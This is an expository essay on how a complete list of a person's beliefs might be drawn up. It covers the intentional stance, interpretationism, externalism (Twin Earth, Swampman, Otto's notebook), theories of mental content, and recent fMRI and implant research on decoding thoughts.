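### Clams, lecterns and thermostats

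If successful prediction is enough for belief, many things have beliefs. Dennett himself applies the strategy to clams, which stay shut while they "believe" there is danger. When a paramecium, a single-celled organism, bumps into an obstacle, it backs away and swims off in a new direction. Johnson-Laird remarks in *Dennett's Ark* that it is natural to suppose the paramecium has noticed the obstacle and decided to go another way. We could even predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there.

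Dennett does not count the lectern as a believer because we already knew it would stay put, so attributing beliefs to it does not help us predict what it will do. But he is willing to count a thermostat, which might have about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. He admits that these are hardly beliefs about rooms or boilers, since the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train.

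Suppose engineers give the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel. Its internal states would then suit far fewer other jobs, so their content would be more specific. Dennett thinks people are at the far end of this scale, and that real belief doesn't suddenly begin at any point along it.

Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, the "unity condition". We should explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if they unite a range of behaviour that no single mechanism explains. A thermostat fails this test if one simple mechanism explains everything it does. But an animal may look for food in many ways, prompted by different sights and smells, without any single chemical process behind them all. The animal's desire for food and its beliefs about how to get it unite these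 behaviours.

Even something that behaved exactly like a person might not have beliefs. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and replies by looking up what comes next. Attributing beliefs to it would predict its replies well, but Block thought it had no intelligence at all. Nobody could build such a machine, because there are far too many possible conversations. Dennett similarly argues that brains must have some compact way of representing the world, because they couldn't store a separate response for every situation. Still, anyone with a full physical record of Block's machine could see how it worked, and Lewis's approach lets the list-maker take that into account.

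### Allowing for irrationality

The intentional stance also seems to require more rationality than people have. Dennett starts by assuming that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs and never contradict themselves, then weakens this assumption as necessary. It clearly needs weakening for Cherniak's Smith, who uses a lit match to look into a petrol tank. But if we can revise the assumption as much as we like after a prediction fails, we could keep almost any interpretation.

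Dennett replies that the strategy works for people almost all the time. He thinks evolution has made people rational enough for it to work, and that a predictor needs to consider only the inferences that affect what someone is about to do. When people contradict or deceive themselves, he thinks there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. Someone who thinks beliefs are stored items would object that these people do have particular beliefs, which the strategy fails to detect.

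Elliott shows that critics often misread Lewis as looking for the interpretation that makes Karl as rational as possible. Lewis regarded decision theory as an ideal that people only approximate. He thought common sense credits them with "a modicum of rationality", and everyone knows that people forget things and make mistakes. A list of Smith's beliefs can therefore leave out the danger of an explosion.

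### Thirty pounds for a ticket

Perfectly rational behaviour can also fit more than one interpretation. Suppose Marta will pay at most £30 for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains tomorrow. At that price, she gains £70 if it rains and loses £30 if it doesn't. Since £30 is the most she will pay, the gain and loss must balance when she weights each by its probability.

Let p be the probability that Marta gives to rain. If a pound is worth the same to her in either weather,

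70p = 30(1 − p), so p = 0.30.

But a pound may be worth twice as much to her if it rains, perhaps because she will have to pay for taxis. In that case,

2 × 70p = 30(1 − p), so p = 30/170 = 0.176.

She may therefore think rain has a 30% chance and value money equally whether or not it rains, or think it has a 17.6% chance and value money more if it rains. Both readings explain why she stops at £30.

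Offering her more bets won't show which reading is right. A bet that changes her wealth by a pounds if it rains and by b pounds if it doesn't has an expected utility of 0.3a + 0.7b on the 30% reading and 0.353a + 0.824b on the 17.6% reading. The second formula is the first multiplied by about 1.18, so both readings rank all such bets in the same order.

New information may not distinguish the two readings either. Suppose Marta hears a forecast that is twice as likely to come before a wet day as before a dry one. Her probability of rain rises from 0.30 to 0.46 on one reading and from 0.176 to 0.30 on the other. On both readings, she will now pay at most about £46 for the ticket.

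Decision theorists have proved that preferences can determine a person's probabilities, but only under strong assumptions. Leonard Savage's 1954 version, for instance, assumes that the value of a prize doesn't depend on the circumstances in which someone receives it, which would rule out Marta's need for taxis. Elliott argues that Lewis never expected preferences alone to determine beliefs and desires.

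Dennett thought that rival interpretations would hardly matter in practice for creatures as complicated as people. He cited the computer scientist John McCarthy, who compared interpretation to codebreaking. If each letter in a coded message stands for another, a three-letter message could mean "cat", "dog" or many other things. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1949 that a message of 30 letters nearly always has only one solution. Similarly, a long record of someone's behaviour should rule out wildly different sets of beliefs.

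However, a longer message helps rule out only decipherings that are not systematically connected. Marta's two readings are connected by a formula, so they also agree about each new bet. Codebreakers also know that the message is in English. An interpreter needs some comparable knowledge of what people are likely to believe and want.

### Breaking the tie

Charity could provide that knowledge. If Marta has just read a reliable forecast of a 30% chance of rain, and she usually trusts forecasts, the 30% reading is better. If the forecast said about 18% and she has no other way home in the rain, the reading with the taxis is better. Lewis's list-maker can use this evidence because the physical record includes the light that reached her eyes from the forecast.

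In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2019), Robert Williams relies on what he calls substantive rationality. People are structurally rational if their beliefs, desires and actions fit together, and Marta passes this test on either reading. To be substantively rational, they must also respond well to their evidence and to what is worth caring about. Williams first works out what a person perceives and what options they have, then looks for the beliefs and desires that make them most reasonable. Elliott thinks it would be better to work all of this out together, because what people believe can affect what they see and which options they think they have.

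Assuming that people are reasonable can also produce the wrong answer. If Marta is a pessimist who ignores forecasts, she may put the chance of rain at 46% and value money half as much when it rains. This would also lead her to stop at £30, so an interpreter who assigns her sensible beliefs will miss her pessimism.

Lewis's preference for natural contents, which favoured addition over quus, can also break ties between desires. Suppose a man born on a Tuesday eats well and gives up smoking. He may want a long life. Or he may want a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks. As long as he knows when he was born, either desire will lead him to do the same things. Lewis would choose the simpler one, because common sense presumes that people don't have such gerrymandered desires. Elliott notes that naturalness is only one of several such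 considerations, which mainly serve to choose between interpretations that explain the person's behaviour equally well.

Facts about the brain could help too. In his postscripts, Lewis rejects interpreting Karl in isolation and compares him to a defective calculator of a mass-produced model, the Texas Instruments 58C. In this model, a certain hardware state normally stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. A defective calculator in that state has that number in the register, even though the state doesn't have its usual effects. In the same way, Karl might believe he is a fool because he is in a state that plays the role of that belief in most people, whatever it does in him.

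The list-maker could apply this to Marta. Her brain might have one state that changes with the look of the sky and another that changes with the cost of getting home. If the first state has the setting that usually leads people to judge the chance of rain to be 30%, that supports the 30% reading. But this works only if people's brains are similar enough. Lewis acknowledged that they might differ so much that the relevant group would contain only Karl himself, as he is and as he might have been. It may also be unclear whether to use, for example, all human beings or only people with Karl's upbringing, and different choices may lead the list-maker to assign different beliefs.

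### What to do with equally good interpretations

In 1974, Lewis accepted that there might be several imperfect interpretations of a person, each compromising on different constraints. His example was a compulsive thief whose desires are confused. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could satisfy every constraint and still assign someone different beliefs. If anyone proved this possible, he would conclude that a constraint was missing. This makes his position very hard to refute, since he could treat any counterexample as a reason to look for another constraint.

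Most everyday beliefs probably have one best interpretation. Whether Marta thinks the chance of rain is 30% or 17.6%, she believes that tickets cost money and rain is wet. Ties between interpretations are more likely for exact degrees of belief and for people who are confused or deceive themselves.

Lewis suggests two ways of describing someone when the best interpretations conflict. The cautious way is to include only what all the interpretations agree on. Marta's list would then include the belief that rain is less likely than not, but no exact probability. The "more daring" way is to include everything that any of the interpretations attributes to her. Her list would then give the chance of rain as both 30% and 17.6%, and could mislead anyone who used it to predict what she would do.

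A better catalogue would have a main list of what the best interpretations share, followed by each complete alternative, with its beliefs and desires kept together. Combining the 17.6% chance of rain with an equal value for money implies that Marta would pay up to £17.60 for the ticket, while combining the 30% chance with the double value for money implies that she would pay up to about £46.

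## Adding the surroundings and the history

Imagine two people who are exact physical duplicates, down to the last molecule. It seems obvious that one list of beliefs would be correct for both of them. Since the 1970s, many philosophers have argued that it might not be, because what people believe depends partly on where they live, how others around them use words, and what has happened to them. This view is called externalism. If it is right, a list-maker who has a complete record of a brain still needs more information. (Lewis's record of Karl already covered some of this.)

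### Oscar's saucepan

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagined Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth. The liquid in its lakes and taps looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Yet Putnam holds that when a man on Earth named Oscar said "water" then, he was talking about H2O, and that his double on Twin Earth, using the same word, was talking about XYZ.

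The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* points out a flaw in this example: human bodies are mostly water, so Oscar and Twin Oscar couldn't be exact duplicates. Another of Putnam's examples avoids the problem. On Twin Earth, saucepans are made of molybdenum, which people there call "aluminium", and only an expert could tell the two metals apart. Suppose Oscar and Twin Oscar, who know nothing about metals, each look at a saucepan and think "this is aluminium". The argument has three premises.

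1. Oscar and Twin Oscar are physically identical from the skin inwards.
2. Oscar's word "aluminium" refers to aluminium, and Twin Oscar's refers to molybdenum.
3. If their words refer to different metals, the beliefs they express with those words have different contents.

So the physical state of someone's body doesn't determine what they believe. Oscar's list should contain "believes that this saucepan is aluminium", and Twin Oscar's "believes that this saucepan is molybdenum".

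The second premise is the most disputed. Putnam defends it by arguing that someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" intends the name to cover whatever is the same liquid as what is in the glass, even if chemists take a long time to find out what that includes. So an English speaker in 1750 who called a glass of XYZ "water" would have been wrong, even though nobody could have corrected him. *Externalism without Essentialism* objects that Putnam's verdict on Twin Earth depends on the further assumption that each kind has an essence, which the way scientists actually classify things doesn't support.

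Gabriel Segal raises a different objection, based on phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought escaped from things when they burned. Phlogiston doesn't exist, so the concept couldn't have got its content from phlogiston in the chemists' surroundings. They could still reason with the concept, and Segal suspects that people can reason with the concept of aluminium without getting its content from their surroundings either.

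Putnam concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head". The philosopher Tyler Burge thinks this is misleading. According to *Foundations of Mind*, a review of his essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge holds that the twins have different thoughts and that those thoughts are in their heads, but that what makes them different lies partly outside. Davidson compared this to sunburn. A sunburn is a condition of someone's skin, but a doctor who examined only the skin couldn't tell it from an identical burn caused by a lamp.

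### Arthritis in the thigh

Other people's use of words can matter as much as metals and liquids do. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, describes a man who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, including that his wrists hurt more than his ankles. He also thinks it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis affects only the joints. The man accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

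Burge then imagines the man living a physically identical life in a community where doctors and dictionaries use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, including some outside the joints. The man has the same pains, hears and speaks the same words, and goes through the same brain states until he reports his fear to the doctor. But he has never learned a word that means arthritis, and Burge concludes that he probably has no beliefs about arthritis.

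The first man's list should therefore contain the false belief that he has arthritis in his thigh. The second man's list needs a new word, perhaps "tharthritis", for the wider group of ailments. It should contain the belief that he has tharthritis in his thigh, which may well be true. Every other entry about arthritis on the second man's list also changes, including the one about his wrists.

The argument assumes that someone who uses a common word, and lets experts correct him, has beliefs about whatever the word means in his community. Segal rejects this, finding it odd to credit a man with the concept of arthritis if he doesn't know that it is a disease of the joints. He thinks both men have the same private concept, which fits no English word, so a single entry would describe both. But when the doctor corrected the first man, he decided he had been wrong about his thigh. This counts against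 Segal's view, because if the man had been using a private concept that covered his thigh, he would have learned only that he had picked the wrong word.

### Swampman

In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), Davidson imagines that lightning destroys him as he stands in a swamp. By coincidence, it also turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and appears to write philosophy.

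Davidson argues that Swampman has no thoughts. People can recognise only what they have met before, and can mean something by a word only if they have learned it. Swampman has never met anyone or learned anything. If Davidson is right, the correct list of beliefs has many thousands of entries for Davidson just before the lightning and none for the replica just after it.

Ruth Millikan had described a similar accidental double in 1984, but she was more concerned with its lack of evolutionary history. In *On Swampkinds* (2014), she also asks whether the disagreement is merely about words. William James described campers arguing over whether a man who circled a tree had gone round a squirrel that kept its belly towards him. The answer depends on which sense of "go round" is meant. Believers normally have an evolved brain, a history of learning, a certain kind of wiring, and certain dealings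 with the world. Swampman has the wiring without the history, so perhaps people can likewise choose whether to call his states beliefs.

Millikan goes further, arguing that Swampman lacks the shared ancestry that keeps human beings alike and lets psychologists learn about people in general by studying a few of them. His organs also have no functions, since natural selection didn't shape them for anything. If his brain isn't for anything, he can't use it correctly or incorrectly, and Millikan concludes that he thinks neither truly nor falsely.

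Many people find it hard to accept Davidson's verdict that Swampman has no beliefs. A neighbour who assumed that Swampman believed the key was under the mat would predict his behaviour as well as she had predicted Davidson's, so a dispositionalist could give Swampman most of Davidson's list straight away. The case is weaker evidence for externalism than Twin Earth, because people who already doubt that beliefs need a history have little reason to share Davidson's verdict.

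A person's history can affect what his beliefs are about. Suppose someone moves Oscar to Twin Earth while he is asleep. When he wakes up and calls a molybdenum saucepan "aluminium", he is wrong, because his beliefs are still about the metal he grew up with. But after many years of cooking and shopping there, his beliefs will plausibly be about molybdenum. Oscar wouldn't notice the change. Burge accepts that Oscar can't always tell whether two of his thoughts have the same content, but thinks Oscar still knows what he is thinking each time. So the list-maker couldn't find out when to change the entry by asking Oscar.

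### A frog and a pellet

Even if surroundings and history matter, the list-maker still needs a theory of how they give a state its content. A standard test case is a frog that catches flies. When something small and dark moves past, certain neurons in the frog's visual system become active and the frog snaps. It also snaps at a small lead pellet an experimenter flicks past. Snapping at the pellet is a mistake if the neurons' active state means "fly" or "food", but not if it means "small dark moving thing". The state may be too simple to be a belief, but a theory that doesn't determine what it means will probably have trouble with beliefs too.

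The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. Flies and pellets both cause the frog's state, so the state would mean "fly or pellet", and the frog could never be wrong. Likewise, someone who took blowing paper for a cat would be correctly representing "cat or paper". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and most of the theories below are attempts to solve it.

Fred Dretske's informational theory starts from what a state indicates. In his strict sense, a state indicates a fly only if the probability of a fly, given that state and the background conditions, is 1. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, but it would not if squirrels rang doorbells too. The frog's state indicates a fly in a pond where only flies are small, dark and moving, but it indicates only a small dark moving thing in a laboratory full of pellets.

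Indication alone can't explain mistakes, because a state can't indicate a fly that isn't there. Dretske later proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, which depends on what evolution or learning selected it to indicate. If the frog's state acquired the function of indicating flies, the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet.

However, whatever indicated flies to the frog's ancestors also indicated small dark moving things, and small moving shadows on the retina. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes how Dretske found this difficulty in bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets normally guide them down to mud that is free of the oxygen that would harm them, but someone with a bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. Their magnets may then be misrepresenting where the safe mud is, or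 correctly representing the direction of the local magnetic field.

Dretske suggested that only animals that can keep learning new ways to detect a thing have states that are definitely about that thing. If a frog could also learn to detect flies by their buzz or smell, its state would not be about any fixed set of signs. But Barry Loewer pointed out that learning ends at death. By then, the frog will have learned only a limited set of signs, and its state might have been about those instead of flies.

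Jerry Fodor's causal theory tries to identify which of a mental state's causes the state is about, without appealing to history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, he published it in 1987 and refined it in 1990. Suppose a woman sometimes mistakes a cow for a horse on a dark night. Cows trigger her "horse" state only because horses do. If horses stopped triggering it, cows would stop too, but she could learn not to mistake cows for horses and still recognise horses. Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence, and on his theory it makes the state about horses.

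The frog's case has no such asymmetry between flies and pellets, since both trigger the state by being small, dark and moving. Fodor accepted that the state is about small dark moving things, so snapping at a pellet is not a mistake. The main difficulty is showing which connections depend on which. There are many ways to stop horses from triggering the woman's state, and the list-maker would need to choose among them without assuming that the state is about horses. Fodor's theory also applies to an "intact" perceiver, which seems to mean one whose senses are working properly. The list-maker would then need a further theory of what counts as working properly.

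Teleological theories make that idea central. They usually hold that a part's function is what natural selection favoured it for. Karen Neander defines this as what parts of that type did that helped the animal's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so caused selection for the genes behind the part. Hearts pump and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have them. The theories allow for mistakes because a part can have a function and fail to perform it.

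Millikan looks at the systems that use a state, which she calls its consumers. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when they caught something nutritious, so on her view the state means roughly "frog food", and the frog is mistaken when it snaps at a pellet. Neander looks instead at what the visual system evolved to respond to. She takes the state to mean something like "small, dark and moving", so the frog is right about the pellet even though it gets nothing to eat. It would be wrong if damaged neurons made it snap at a large, motionless stone.

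Their disagreement illustrates what PhilPapers' *Teleological Accounts of Mental Content* calls the main objection to these theories, which is that functions are too indefinite to determine content. Detecting a small dark thing, catching a fly and getting food all helped the same ancestors on the same occasions. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes a similar case, in which neurons might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot. It adds that people are reluctant to accept that there is no answer to which of these the neurons represent.

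Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin object that teleological theories explain only a relation to the world that is poorer than genuine content. Mann and Pain (2022) defend the theories in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*. They show that the objection relies on two requirements: that content can be true or false, and that it represents a thing in one way rather than another.

On inferential-role theories, a state gets its content from how it interacts with other states. Suppose a brain has a symbol * that joins two sentences. If someone who believes P and Q tends to form the belief P\*Q, and someone who believes P\*Q tends to believe P and to believe Q, then * probably means "and". The frog's state leads to a snap, but the frog doesn't go on to infer that the thing has wings or will taste good. On these theories, the state therefore has at most a very thin content, perhaps "something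 to snap at, over there".

The main difficulty is holism, as with Mrs T. If every inference contributes to meaning, learning one new fact about flies slightly changes the meaning of "fly" and of every concept connected to it. The list-maker could almost never give two people the same entry. These theories also seem to work better for "and" than for "aluminium", since Oscar and Twin Oscar make all the same inferences about their saucepans.

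Philosophers disagree about how much this work achieved. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports a conversation with three philosophers who considered it settled that the project had failed and that nobody had solved the disjunction problem. The post credits Dretske, Millikan and Fodor with important progress.

### Information and use

Much of the disagreement about the frog comes from looking at different parts of the same process. Chalmers distinguishes the information a state carries, which depends on what causes the state, from the state's use, which depends on what the state causes. Something small and dark moving past causes the frog's state, and the state causes behaviour that usually gets the frog a meal. Neander bases her answer, "small, dark and moving", on the information, and Millikan bases hers, "frog food", on the use.

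An animal's physical state can carry information that the animal never uses. For example, a frog's fly-detecting neurons are presumably more active in summer than in autumn, so a biologist could use their activity to estimate the time of year. That doesn't mean the neurons represent the season, because nothing in the frog uses their activity to respond to it.

The information the neurons carry can also change while their use stays the same. Suppose 95 of every 100 of the frog's snaps are at flies in the pond, but only 5 of every 100 in the laboratory. In the laboratory, the neurons are a poor guide to flies, but they still control the frog's tongue in the same way. A list-maker who relied only on present correlations would have to change the entry when the frog was moved there.

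Chalmers thinks that information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use works better for those but often leaves more than one interpretation open, as it did with Marta's ticket. Many philosophers now combine the two. (Researchers who study neural networks can test them separately, by reading a state and by altering it.)

### Keeping the list inside the head

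Some philosophers hope to save a catalogue based on the brain alone by listing only narrow content, which any exact duplicate of the person would share. Wide content also depends on the person's surroundings. Segal thinks ordinary beliefs already have narrow content. Others accept what Putnam and Burge say about ordinary beliefs but think beliefs also have a second, narrow content.

Narrow content is appealing partly because it seems to explain what people do. Oscar and Twin Oscar both reach for the saucepan, and the causes of their movements are inside their heads. Fodor argued in 1987 that psychology therefore needs a kind of content that they share. Burge replied that scientists often classify things by their normal surroundings. A heart and an organ that pumps waste are different organs, even if a surgeon could successfully swap them. Fodor later gave up the idea that psychology needs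 narrow content.

Narrow content also helps describe people who are mistaken but not irrational. In an example from Saul Kripke, Pierre grows up in France believing that "Londres" is pretty. He later moves to London, learns English, and comes to believe that "London" is not pretty, without realising that both names refer to the same city. In terms of wide content, he contradicts himself. A narrow list could record that he thinks the city he heard about in France is pretty and the city he lives in isn't, which makes his mistake easy to understand.

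The obvious way to write narrow entries is to replace words like "water" with descriptions, but the words in those descriptions may also depend on the surroundings. For example, the list-maker could write "the clear liquid around here", which fits both Oscar and Twin Oscar because "around here" picks out a different place for each of them. But "liquid" has a technical meaning that Oscar doesn't know, so its meaning may itself depend on the surroundings. If the list-maker replaces "liquid" with another description, the words in that one may have the same problem.

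Trees are a harder case, because Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two were exactly the same. A description such as "a large tree that loses its leaves" would therefore give him one entry for both trees, where he seems to have two. The list-maker could write "the tree that experts around here call an elm", but that works only if Putnam has some thought of experts and names when he thinks about an elm.

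Narrow content can also be treated as a rule that takes a person's surroundings and gives the wide content of their belief. For the twins' belief about saucepans, the rule gives a belief about aluminium for someone who grew up on Earth and a belief about molybdenum for someone who grew up on Twin Earth. But the rule is hard to put into words, because any sentence the list-maker writes will already have a wide content.

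A narrow list leaves out which things in the world a person's beliefs are about. It can't show that different metals would make Oscar's and Twin Oscar's beliefs true, or that Pierre has contradictory opinions about the same city. Some philosophers therefore doubt that narrow content is content at all, because content is supposed to determine what would make a belief true or false, and the state of Oscar's brain doesn't determine that. Even Ned Block, who identified narrow content with a state's role in reasoning, left open whether it was a kind of content.

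In *The Components of Content* (1995), Chalmers argues that narrow content has truth conditions of its own. Roughly, for each way Oscar's surroundings might turn out to be, we can ask whether his belief would then be true. "This saucepan is aluminium" would be true if the pan were the same metal as most of what people around him call "aluminium", and false if a dishonest shopkeeper had sold him tin. Twin Oscar's belief would be true in the same cases and false in the same cases, so the twins share a content that can be true or false.

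Chalmers suggests three ways to deal with the surroundings when cataloguing an AI system's attitudes. The list-maker could add them to the input, though it isn't obvious how to specify them and some of the facts may be unknown. A second option is to list only narrow content. The third is to use facts about the surroundings where they are available and otherwise use descriptions like "the clear liquid around here", which Chalmers thinks usually explain nearly as much.

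The best choice may depend on what the list is for. Putnam (1982), in *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, says he would translate a Twin Earth remark about a glass of water with the English word "water", and would add a footnote about XYZ only for some purposes. The footnote isn't needed for predicting whether Twin Oscar will reach for the glass, but a chemist ordering supplies from him would need to know that his "water" is XYZ.

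### Otto's notebook

All these views assume that the list-maker knows where the person ends and the surroundings begin. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers question this with the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of everything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in his notebook and goes to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is good, remembers the address and goes there too.

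Clark and Chalmers argue that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, and that Otto believed it before he looked it up in his notebook. The notebook does for him what memory does for her. He always has it with him, consults it easily, trusts it automatically, and wrote the address there because he accepted it as true. If Clark and Chalmers are right, the notebook is part of the system whose beliefs the list-maker is listing.

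They also imagine a Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but has written "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. The list of his beliefs should have a different address, and he will walk to a different place. Oscar and Twin Oscar, by contrast, behave exactly alike. What is outside Otto's head affects what he does next, so his case depends less on a theory of meaning than theirs does.

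One could object that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns where the museum is when he reads it. Critics have added that ink on paper, unlike a memory, gets its meaning from people who can read it. Clark and Chalmers reply that explaining Otto's actions by a belief about the notebook adds an unnecessary step, because he uses the notebook as routinely as Inga uses her memory. But it is hard to say how routine the use must be, since a woman may consult her phone just as often, or rely on her husband to remember all their friends' birthdays.

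An access table could include the facts about Otto without settling whether his notebook is part of him. One row would list the address as available when he has the notebook, and another would leave the address blank for when he has lost the notebook. The list-maker would still need to read the notebook, but that would be much easier than reading Inga's neurons.

### What the input must contain

The views differ over how much the list-maker needs to know besides the brain's present state. *Naturalizing Semantics* (1990) contrasts Fodor, who appeals to dependencies that hold at the present time, with Dretske, who appeals to how a state acquired its function. In Putnam's and Burge's examples, the list-maker needs some history as well as the present surroundings, as the case of Oscar's move shows.

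| View | What the list-maker needs besides the brain's state |
|---|---|
| Narrow content, or inferential role within the head | Nothing |
| Clark and Chalmers on Otto | The notebook, and how Otto uses it |
| Dretske's theory of indication | What goes with each state in the present surroundings |
| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | What would trigger each state, and which connections depend on which |
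| Putnam and Burge | The materials and language community in which the person acquired their concepts |
| Davidson on Swampman | The person's own past dealings with people and things |
| Dretske's later theory | What evolution or learning recruited each state to indicate |
| Millikan and Neander | The species' evolutionary history, as well as any relevant learning |

In ordinary cases, the list-maker doesn't have to gather all of this information. An English speaker on Earth can write "Oscar believes that this saucepan is aluminium" without testing the metal, because her word and Oscar's refer to the same stuff. She could have written a correct entry about water in 1750, before anyone knew its formula. But she would make mistakes about someone who had grown up on Twin Earth, however well she knew his brain.

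Missing history is harder to make up for. If the record began a minute after the lightning struck, it would show a man in a swamp with a brain physically identical to Davidson's and apparent memories of Davidson's life. On Davidson's view, the list-maker would need to know what had happened a minute earlier before listing any beliefs.

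## What has been read out of brains

Researchers have only partial records of living human brains, such as scans of blood flow and signals from a few hundred electrodes. With these they have made real progress in reading active thoughts, meaning what a person is hearing, picturing or silently saying at the time. They know much less about how to read a person's stored beliefs.

### Learning from known answers

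To read a thought, researchers usually train a program, called a decoder, on examples where they already know the answer. For instance, they might play a story to someone in a scanner and train the decoder to link patterns of brain activity to the meanings of the words. They then record the person's brain during a new story and use the decoder to find the words that best account for the activity.

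Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues published a well-known decoder of this kind in 2023. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. According to Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model*, three participants listened to podcasts and radio shows for 16 hours over 15 sessions. A single fMRI image can cover the responses to about 20 words, so the researchers had a language model propose likely wordings and kept those that best fitted the images.

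The output usually captured the gist rather than the exact words. In an example from NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet" and the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". This is impressive for a scan of blood flow, but too inaccurate for a list of beliefs. The decoder changed "I" to "she", and someone without a licence may already be learning to drive.

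The decoders also worked to some extent on imagined speech. When participants imagined telling one of five short stories, the researchers could identify which story from the decoders' output. When participants watched silent films, the decoders produced rough descriptions of the events.

Participants could also stop the decoder from reproducing what they were hearing by naming animals or telling themselves a different story while they listened. A decoder trained on one person failed on another, which seemed to protect anyone who refused to spend hours training one. That protection is now weaker. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* describes how decoders were transferred between people by comparing their brains' responses to silent films. The new person still has to lie in a scanner and watch the films.

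*Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) reports that decoding accuracy was still rising after 13.5 hours of training data per person. It also reports that current decoders capture grammar better than meaning, but listing beliefs depends more on meaning.

### Captions for remembered scenes

*Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) decoded scenes rather than speech. Six people watched more than 2,000 short videos and later recalled 72 of them with their eyes closed. Each person took part for about 17 hours, including nearly 12 for training.

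Other people had written 20 captions for each video. A language model converted the captions into numbers that reflect their meaning, and Horikawa trained a decoder to predict those numbers from brain activity. To describe a new scene, a second program started with a meaningless placeholder and repeatedly inserted or replaced words. After each round, it kept the versions whose numbers were closest to those decoded from the brain.

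After 100 rounds, the descriptions were good enough to pick out the video a person was watching from 100 possibilities about half the time. For recalled videos, they were good enough nearly 40% of the time in the best participants. Chance was 1% for both. These results came from averaging five viewings or recalls of each video, though Horikawa also obtained understandable descriptions from single recalls.

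The method seems to find some information about who is doing what to whom, as well as which concepts are active. "A bird eats a snake" and "a snake eats a bird" contain the same concepts but express different propositions. When Horikawa shuffled the words in the descriptions, the shuffled versions matched the brain activity less well and were worse at distinguishing the videos. Leaving out the brain's language areas made little difference.

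However, the videos mostly showed ordinary events. A decoder that detected only a man, a dog and biting could still produce the right description, a dog biting a man, because that is what usually happens. Horikawa acknowledges that the method needs testing on unusual scenes, such as a man biting a dog.

The recall results also need some caution, because participants read a description of each video just before imagining it. Descriptions generated from the reading period were less accurate, which suggests imagining the scene did contribute. Horikawa calls the method an "interpretive interface" rather than a literal reconstruction, since the captions and language models also shape the output. For example, the captions covered only what was visible, so the decoded descriptions rarely mention emotions.

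### Silent sentences

Electrodes inside the brain can follow speech much more closely than a scanner can. *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026) reports that Casey Harrell, who lost his voice to ALS, has used an implant to communicate more than 1.9 million words over nearly two years, at about 56 words a minute. But the implant decodes his attempts to speak, so someone listing his beliefs would learn from it only what he chose to say.

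Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, decoded words that people said silently, without trying to speak. They worked with four people with paralysis who had electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement. In a test with seven words, where chance was 14.3%, they identified one woman's silent words 72.6% of the time, compared with 97.9% when she tried to say the words aloud.

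Three of the participants then silently spoke whole sentences, which a decoder turned into text in real time. The researchers had trained it on up to an hour of silent speech along with earlier recordings of attempted speech. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. Two participants also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates between 26% and 54%. (These figures can't be compared directly with Horikawa's. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, point out that picking a candidate, transcribing exact words and recovering a meaning require different tests, even though all three produce text.)

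Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that nobody had asked for. One participant had to remember a sequence of three arrows, such as up, right, up. The researchers could decode the directions better than chance, probably because she was repeating the words to herself. They couldn't when she had to remember only one arrow, or when she memorised the movements as a drawing. Two other participants counted coloured shapes, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted.

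Ordinary thinking was much harder to decode. The researchers asked people to think about things such as a favourite film quotation, and the output was mostly gibberish with the occasional plausible phrase. They didn't publish the phrases because they couldn't tell whether these reflected what anyone had thought.

A decoder trained only on attempted speech could still pick up some inner speech, so a user might reveal something by accident. Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards: training a decoder to treat inner speech as silence, and building another that started only after the user silently said a keyword. In tests with one participant, the second system detected the keyword with 98.75% accuracy. Both safeguards help someone who wants to use the device, but the tests don't show whether a person could hide inner speech from someone determined to decode it.

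Results from other parts of the brain vary widely. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* describes two people with electrodes in the supramarginal gyrus, a region towards the back of the brain. A decoder identified 79% of the words one person said silently, but about a quarter of the other's.

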